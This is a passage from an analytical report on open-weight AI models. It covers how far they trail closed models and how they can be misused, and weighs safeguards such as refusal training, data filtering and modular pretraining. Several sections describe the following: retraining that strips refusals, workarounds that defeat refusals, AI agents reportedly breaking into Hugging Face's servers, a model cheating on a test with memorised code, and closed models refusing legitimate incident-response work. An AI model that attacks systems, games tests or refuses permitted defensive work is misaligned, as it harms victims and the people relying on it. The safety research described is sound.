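The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They estimate that the best publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones, so restrictions can provide only that much extra time. They would rather spend money on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, and on controlling the materials and equipment needed for a biological attack.

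Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is security software. For years there have been freely available programs that find flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them to make software safer. Defenders also know their own systems better than attackers do. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

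A buffer of a few months is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but it also gives defenders little time. If defences take 18 months and the buffer is three, society is exposed for 15 months unless the work starts early. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US government as poor at the coordinated work that defence requires. Even a short delay could therefore be useful, if defenders used the time.

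Toner is also unsure that adaptation will be enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and political conflict, she doubts society would cope. Her argument covers only misuse by people. Society has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but has never dealt with machines more capable than itself.

### Concentration of power

Some people favour open models because they fear that a few companies or governments will control AI. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, Elon Musk argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had it alone. Similarly, Yann LeCun said in a 2024 podcast interview that the concentration of power in proprietary AI systems was a greater danger than any other.

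Kapoor and colleagues explain that open weights let more people choose what a model will and will not do, which the developer of a closed model decides alone. Businesses can also build products without depending on one supplier. If they adapt their models in different ways, they are less likely to all suffer from the same flaw. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power.

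Bostrom also argues that when everyone has the same methods, whoever owns the most computing power has the advantage, which tends to favour existing governments and wealthy companies. But if advanced AI needs only one more clever idea, a small group could add it to everyone else's shared work and take the lead. Openness makes it less likely overall that one developer monopolises AI, but it does not determine who gains influence instead.

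How well open weights spread power also depends on scaling. During a plateau, a published model can give everyone something close to the best AI available. If training gains continue, an open model that is a year behind gives customers an alternative and limits what companies with closed models can charge, but those companies can still use much better models themselves. With inference scaling, the same weights are more useful to whoever can afford to run them for longer. Ord is most concerned that a company or government could secretly use a million times the usual amount of inference on its own important tasks.

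*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests spreading influence in other ways, such as giving outside researchers and auditors special access to closed models and involving the public in decisions about them. These options carry less risk of misuse, but the companies whose power they are supposed to limit can withdraw them. If a company publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, which limits its power over outsiders but also prevents it from cutting off people who misuse the model.

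### Why the same forecast can support either policy

Someone can expect very fast progress and still want powerful models to be open. A person who thinks superintelligence is close may fear a single company controlling it more than criminals using it, or may believe that the leading models will protect society against weaker ones. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* also expects rapid progress but reaches the opposite conclusion, because it expects the most capable models to help attackers more than defenders.

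Someone who expects a plateau can also oppose release. If current models can already help a novice make a biological weapon, and no good defence is likely, releasing them would be dangerous even if future models were no better.

LeCun is sceptical about language models and supports openness, and the two views fit together well. If these models are a dead end, publishing them cannot give anyone superintelligence. But someone could still misuse them, for example to help carry out a cyberattack.

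Narayanan and Kapoor also combine openness with an expectation of gradual change. In a talk called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said that AI's transformative effects would unfold over decades. Their 2025 essay of the same name, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

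That disagreement matters less for misuse than it may seem. Businesses take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, but as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026, an attacker does not have to wait for them. Slow economic change is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for openness depends much more on whether defenders can prepare in time. Someone who accepted their economic forecast but doubted that defenders would be ready could reasonably oppose release.

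*Beyond the Binary* proposes making release depend less on these general views. Developers would choose among several levels of access after testing each model, and would publish the weights only if they could show that doing so was safe. This would let a developer publish this year's model without promising to publish the next. But developers have no agreed standard for how safe a model must be, and tests cannot completely replace forecasts. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so a developer has to consider what people could do with them after several years of cheaper computing and better training methods.

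## How quickly open-weight models catch up

Keeping a model closed gains more time if open-weight models are far behind. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up.

### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model with at least the same score, and count the months between their releases. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scores 153.5. The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, but more than eight counting from GPT-5, whose score is closer to Kimi's.

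The choice of test can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview, an early version of o1, on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of tests, on which open models took 8.5 months to catch up, and did so with a revised version of R1.

Measuring the lag only on the day an open model comes out also understates the average lag. If a new open leader appears every three months and is four months behind on release, the lag grows to seven months before the next one arrives, and averages 5.5 months. Epoch AI's latest method accounts for this by measuring the lag on every day of the period.

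All these methods measure how long ago closed models reached the level open models are at now. They don't predict how long open models will take to match today's best closed models.

### The estimates

Epoch AI publishes the most regular estimates of how quickly open-weight models catch up, several of which appear in its *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), gives its July 2026 results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

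| Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 (Epoch AI) | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (CAISI) | 8 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of the ECI (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

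The gap has varied widely around these averages. Epoch AI found that it closed completely for a while in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reopened when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thought the lag was holding at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months. Lambert, who helps build open models, was surprised that the lag was so short, given how much more the leading American companies spend.

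Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open models. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models match the first leading closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. However, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend. Even if the pattern is real, the overall lag might not shrink, because closed models keep improving while open ones catch up with the first model of the era.

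The lag also depends on the kind of work. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, but the result suggests that open models are further behind on long tasks.

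AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But closed models made unusually large gains in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match those gains. Epoch AI's longer estimate in October came from different tests, so it is not clear evidence that the gap has widened again.

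A single number for how far open-weight models trail the leading ones can mislead, because the gap varies by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was well behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The size of that gap is uncertain because CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks.

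### Why the points and the months disagree

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap at both four months and 8 ECI points. These figures do not match, because Epoch AI also reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points takes about seven months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's generous definition of catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can still count. The gap in points includes no such allowance. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to exceed the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. The remaining difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the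 90% interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to six to nine months.

The October 2025 figures have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that frontier models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, or roughly 12 a year on average over the period of the October estimate. At that pace, the reported gap of 7 points should equal about seven months of progress, twice the reported lag. Epoch AI again ignored differences that were not statistically significant, but it gave no result under a stricter rule, so part of the mismatch may have another cause. The mismatch could also be due to chance, because the interval for the gap runs from 0 to 14 points.

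Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, so the rise from three months to four is only weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Six or seven months is probably the better ECI estimate of how long open models take to become equally good, rather than how long it takes for the difference to become hard to detect.

### Familiar tests and hidden models

Open models tend to do better on public tests, whose questions developers can see and train for. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI found a larger difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report but eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

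On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. The gap may be smaller on GPQA Diamond partly because of familiarity with the public questions, but the test is also too easy to separate the best models, which already score close to 100%.

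Closed models also benefit from familiarity with the code they are tested on, so familiarity makes open models' lag look too short only if it helps open models more. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

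Private tests can also make open models look worse than they are. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. Some open models do well on private tests. Towards AI's *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks* describes a private test of office work in which GLM-5.2 came third, ahead of GPT-5.5.

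Another part of the gap is hidden because companies do not release every closed model, and release others long after training them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Claude Mythos and the release of Fable 5. If a developer releases a closed model four months after training it, and an open model matches it four months later, the developer's real lead was eight months. Open developers also take time to release their models, which offsets part of this hidden lead.

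### Models that run on a home computer

The best open-weight models are far too large for most home computers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models of any kind.

Epoch AI's text, archived by Longterm Wiki, estimates that open models able to run on one high-end gaming card costing less than $2,500 trail the leading models by 6 to 12 months. Such a card can run models with up to about 40 billion weights, which take up 20 gigabytes at half a byte each. Epoch AI compared models on two sets of exam-style questions, a combined index, and a ranking based on users' votes. It cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks,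 so the lag in real use may be longer. The tests also provide little evidence about performance on the long tasks that AI agents now do, which need extra memory to keep track of the work.

If the pattern holds, restrictions on data centres or hosting companies can delay the spread of a published capability by only about a year, because after that people can run a model with that capability at home.

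### How followers keep up

Open developers have much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. To narrow the gap, open developers need methods that help them more than they help the leaders.

In distillation, a follower trains its model on answers from a stronger one that somebody else paid to develop. This does not take much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to reason like R1.

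| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH, the easier mathematics benchmark, but scored less than half as high as R1 on harder mathematics problems and on science. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much ability distillation had passed on.

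Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed rivals of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation in that case.

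A rough calculation shows what this could mean in months. If the leaders have k times as much effective compute as the followers, and everyone's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the followers are behind by

12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months

With k = 10 and the earlier estimate of twelvefold annual growth from better chips, more spending and better algorithms, the lag is 11 months. If distillation cuts k by a factor of four, to 2.5, the lag falls to a little over four months. These results are close to the range of measured lags, but the inputs are too rough for this to be more than a plausibility check.

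Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. By Epoch AI's estimates, it took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score threefold a year, they explain a factor of only 1.7 over that time. Distillation, better data or an error in the speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute would have to explain the remaining factor of almost seven.

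Followers also copy methods. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and an academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, in seven months with little public information. But the leaders can also learn from everything that open developers publish. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the cost of research.

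Developers that are catching up can also improve a model without repeating its pretraining. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. This spreads existing abilities, the access effect described earlier, but it doesn't bring followers closer to the best models because the leaders' costs fall too.

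### What keeps the leaders ahead

The leading developers can use their extra compute to test more ideas and their larger budgets to hire researchers. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Chinese developers also face export controls on chips. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

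Secrecy would weaken distillation in particular, since followers cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot use. Lambert expects distillation to matter less anyway as reinforcement learning grows, because a model learns from its own attempts instead of a teacher's answers. Followers would have to pay for the compute to generate those attempts themselves. Leaders can also use unreleased models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

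### If progress at the frontier changes speed

The table shows the gap between closed and open models a year after their rates of improvement change. The gap starts at 8 ECI points, and both kinds of model improve by 14 points a year before the change.

| Closed models gain per year | Open models gain per year | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 14 points | 8 points | 7 months |
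| 28 points | 28 points | 8 points | 3 months |
| 28 points | 14 points | 22 points | 9 months |
| 7 points | 7 points | 8 points | 13 months |
| 7 points | 14 points | 1 point | 2 months |
| 0 points | 14 points | None | None |

If all developers progress faster, open-weight models trail closed ones by fewer months and defenders have less time to prepare, even though the gap in ability is no smaller.

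Distillation alone is unlikely to let open models keep up if closed models suddenly start improving faster. If collecting a closed model's answers and training on them takes three months, closed models gain 3.5 points in that time at the current pace and 7 at twice the pace. Copying published methods causes a similar delay. If closed models speed up because of secret methods or AI-led research, open models are more likely to fall behind in points, as in the third row.

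If progress slows because extra compute brings smaller gains, the leaders' money and chips give them less of an advantage, and copying should close most of the gap. If it slows because investors stop paying for larger training runs, followers may run out of money first, and the leaders would keep their existing compute. If the leaders stopped improving altogether, followers that kept their present pace would catch up in about seven months. Distillation could take followers close to the best public models, but they would need their own research or reinforcement learning to match models the leaders kept private.

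Open-weight models can catch up only if capable developers keep publishing weights. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed while publishing many others, so open-weight models could fall further behind even if Chinese companies caught up with American ones.

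## Tests of misuse and safeguards in open-weight models

As open-weight models catch up with closed ones, some of the abilities they gain are dangerous. Researchers have tested how people could misuse released weights and whether safeguards still work once outsiders can alter the model. In 2026, one open model came close to a leading closed model at breaking into software. Outsiders can easily undo the usual safeguard, which is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights seems more durable, but researchers have tried it only on small models.

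### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Because attackers can retrain an open model, OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company released it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not have built it. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, they cut refusals to almost zero with little loss of ability. They then trained the model further on biology, where it could browse the web, and on computer security.

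They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking a closed model.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
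| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

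OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls High, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or computer security. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining. The researchers decided that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

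The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain the others. The tests could also have understated the danger, because the researchers had little specialised training data, gave the model only basic tools, and did not restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

The security result was the most likely to become outdated. Gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches, which are weaknesses of AI agents in general. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

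### GLM-5.3 and software flaws

A year later, an open model, GLM-5.3, did much better. Z.ai launched it in August 2026, and Anthropic published tests of it in September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built a complete exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

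GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time on 100 harder tasks and Mythos Preview 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved none. GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws when working with human researchers, and in one session combined several into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer.

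As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. Two simple workarounds defeated its refusals 64% and 92% of the time. After Anthropic's researchers altered the weights, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work.

Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it benefits if people think open ones are dangerous. But its report cites a CAISI assessment from the same month that also put GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power. This would stop most hobbyists, but a criminal group could rent the hardware. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash also combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

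In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between publishing a security fix and delivering it. Browser developers often put a fix in their public code before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI gave the model a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that version's release. The model built a working exploit for each of six versions, for about $1,000 each. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours to build and let a web page read files on the visitor's computer.

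All six exploits used the same unpublished flaw to escape the part of Firefox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The model rediscovered this flaw each time, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, fixed it after Epoch AI reported it. The method failed on Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying, a hundred times the cost of one Firefox exploit.

Anthropic had run a similar test in June, and Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. The two success rates are not comparable, because GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes to each version. But the earlier test helps show how much risk open weights add, because Anthropic's public models could also build exploits when the company turned off their safeguards. Much of what an attacker gains from GLM-5.3 is therefore freedom from safeguards and account bans. How much this helps an attacker depends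 on how well the closed models' safeguards work.

These tests measure ability in a laboratory, not crimes. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions with their refusals removed. Both findings are evidence of interest, but neither shows how many attacks succeeded because of an open model. The GLM-5.3 results also give no evidence of whether it can help with biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but a model that answers them may still not know anything useful.

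### Leaving knowledge out of the weights

If people can remove refusals, a developer might do better to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models strongly resisted attempts to teach them this material, even with 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text, and kept their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. The study could not show whether the protection would work in a model like Kimi K2, which has about 150 times as many weights.

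Filtering apparently has to be thorough to work. OpenAI filtered hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. The two did about equally well in biology. Comparing two different models is only a rough test, but it gives no sign that the reduction limited gpt-oss's ability in biology.

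Another approach is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that later attempts to retrain the model fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that small changes to an attack could defeat defences that had seemed to hold. Passing such a test therefore shows only that a safeguard resists the attacks the researchers tried, and someone who downloads the model can keep trying others.

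### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also removes knowledge useful to vaccine researchers and security teams. A developer could train a separate model for them, but this would be extremely expensive at the scale of leading models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get several versions of a model from one training run. The work came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

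Researchers added a small module to each layer of a transformer for every sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights, so much of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can delete the module from the public version and keep it in a version for a trusted laboratory. Keeping or deleting each of four modules gives 16 possible versions from one training run.

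To measure how much ability a model has lost, the researchers find how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss. A score of 1 means the model has lost no ability, and 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training. In a small model trained on children's stories, a retained topic scored 0.99 and a deleted one 0.61. Filtering the deleted topic out of the training data gave 0.65, so deleting the module worked about as well as filtering.

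The team then trained models with 800 million weights on ordinary text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering, and was about as resistant to a small retraining attack. But when they attacked a model trained to "unlearn" the knowledge after pretraining, most of it came back.

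Modules had a clear advantage over filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. Scores on the deleted subjects were 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through and the whole model learns from it, while a modular model still tends to store it in the virology module. This matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly, although real labelling errors are unlikely to be as random as those in the experiment.

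The attack in these experiments was weak. It used about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the largest amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and the researchers expect that a bigger attack would recover some of the knowledge. They measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether anyone could use them for a harmful task, and did not test how later training as an assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used the method in any of its products and may never do so.

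### Whether protection lasts as models improve

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models lost a bigger share of the deleted subject and recovered less of it under attack. This is encouraging for developers who want to publish more capable models, but part of the improvement comes from how the team designed the attack. They kept it at half a million tokens while the training data grew, whereas a real attacker could collect more text. Half a million tokens was about one-eightieth of the virology text used to train the model with 800 million weights and, at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, about one five-hundredth of the virology text for the largest model.

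The protection also gets stronger only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. Suppose deleting the virology module leaves today's model with a score of 0.6, and the next model uses ten times the compute but scores 0.3. The new model would then know as much virology as an ordinary model trained with three times the compute of today's full model. The method would have improved, but the public would have a model that knew more virology than the full model it was meant to protect them from.

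More capable models may also be better at working out what their developers removed, or at finding it with a search tool. Some harmful abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai saw hacking skills improve faster than it expected as it extended GLM-5.3's post-training. Finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as fixing one, so removing the first ability could easily damage the second. Filtering is more promising for specialised facts about pathogens, which most users never need.

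### What defenders have gained

The best-documented case of an open-weight model helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face's investigators had to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. They used GLM 5.2 after the closed models they tried first refused much of the work. Fortune (2026) identifies those closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

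The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this let them do in hours what would usually take days and kept the attack data and exposed credentials inside the company. The time saved shows how useful AI was to the investigation, but a closed model might have been just as fast if it had not refused. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models. Even so, the refusals did harm because the company needed help immediately.

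CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI afterwards added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. Programmes like this could provide much of the same benefit without publishing weights. But a company has to join before it is attacked, and must still send its data to someone else.

Some of the largest measured gains in finding flaws did not depend on open weights. Mozilla found 271 flaws with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, and fixed them in a single Firefox release, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. Z.ai says that its own systems and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but it had publicly disclosed only 53 of them when it launched GLM-5.3.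 It did that work before publishing the model's weights.

Open weights probably help most where no AI company has chosen to offer help, such as in small software projects and in hospitals that cannot send out confidential data, though nobody seems to have measured this. One concrete benefit is that outside researchers used an open model to find the Firefox flaw that Epoch AI reported, and Mozilla fixed it. The same experiment showed that an attacker could have exploited the flaw first.

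In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter arguing that open models strengthen defence. Dario Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology. An attack there might be quick to prepare, he argued, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions. The evidence for the companies' view is strongest in computer security, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. However, the Firefox experiment shows that a fix protects people only once they install it.

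### Why the results date quickly

OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack when given no hints. But a safety test covers one model with the tools available at the time, so this result is weaker evidence about what people can do with gpt-oss today.

The models used for comparison also change. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint American and British test in July 2026, in which Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The article suggested that the alarm about open models might therefore be exaggerated. But CAISI found that Kimi K3 did better overall than GLM-5.2, the best open model for such work in June. By September, Anthropic had shown that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on the same benchmark.

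A model that would have added a large marginal risk in 2025 might add none now that anyone can download GLM-5.3. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider total risk as well, and expected that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued.

If progress stopped, these comparisons would stay valid for much longer, and a failed attack would be more reassuring. Epoch AI's failed $100,000 attack on Chrome is weak evidence of what next year's models will do, but if no better model appeared, an attacker would need better tools or a bigger budget. Defenders could also use existing models to find and fix most of the flaws those models can detect.

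A plateau would not make refusals harder to remove, and anyone who read the code for a new security fix could still learn of the flaw before the update reached users. Attackers would also have years to work on the same weights, and computing power would get cheaper each year. They might then use several billion tokens of training to try to break a safeguard that had withstood 300 million.

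## What developers and governments decided, and why

When companies decide whether to release a model, they consider safety tests, how they make money, what rivals have published, and what they expect AI to be able to do in a few years. Such expectations influenced several of the best-known decisions, but they were mostly about how soon AI would become dangerous or rivals would catch up. No major developer seems to have published a model because it expected scaling to stop.

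### How OpenAI became less open

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and the other founders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He was responding to an article about the danger of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He reasoned that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He favoured sharing research for the time being because it helped OpenAI recruit.

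Sutskever wrote the email privately, so it is better evidence of the founders' reasoning than a press release. But OpenAI chose to publish it in 2024 to defend itself in a dispute with Musk.

OpenAI first held back a language model in February 2019, when it published a small version of GPT-2 but withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, because people might use it to mass-produce spam and false news. OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the model, and said the delay would give researchers and governments time to discuss the risks. Two recent Brown University graduates trained their own version about six months later, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

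OpenAI published the full model that November. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and the largest model was only slightly more persuasive than the next largest. Readers gave the largest model's texts an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. The small gain from scaling was an argument for release in this case, but it had been measured rather than forecast.

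OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but never published its weights. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it also kept the model's size secret, citing competition and safety. Because both reasons favoured secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

### Meta's case for openness and its later doubts

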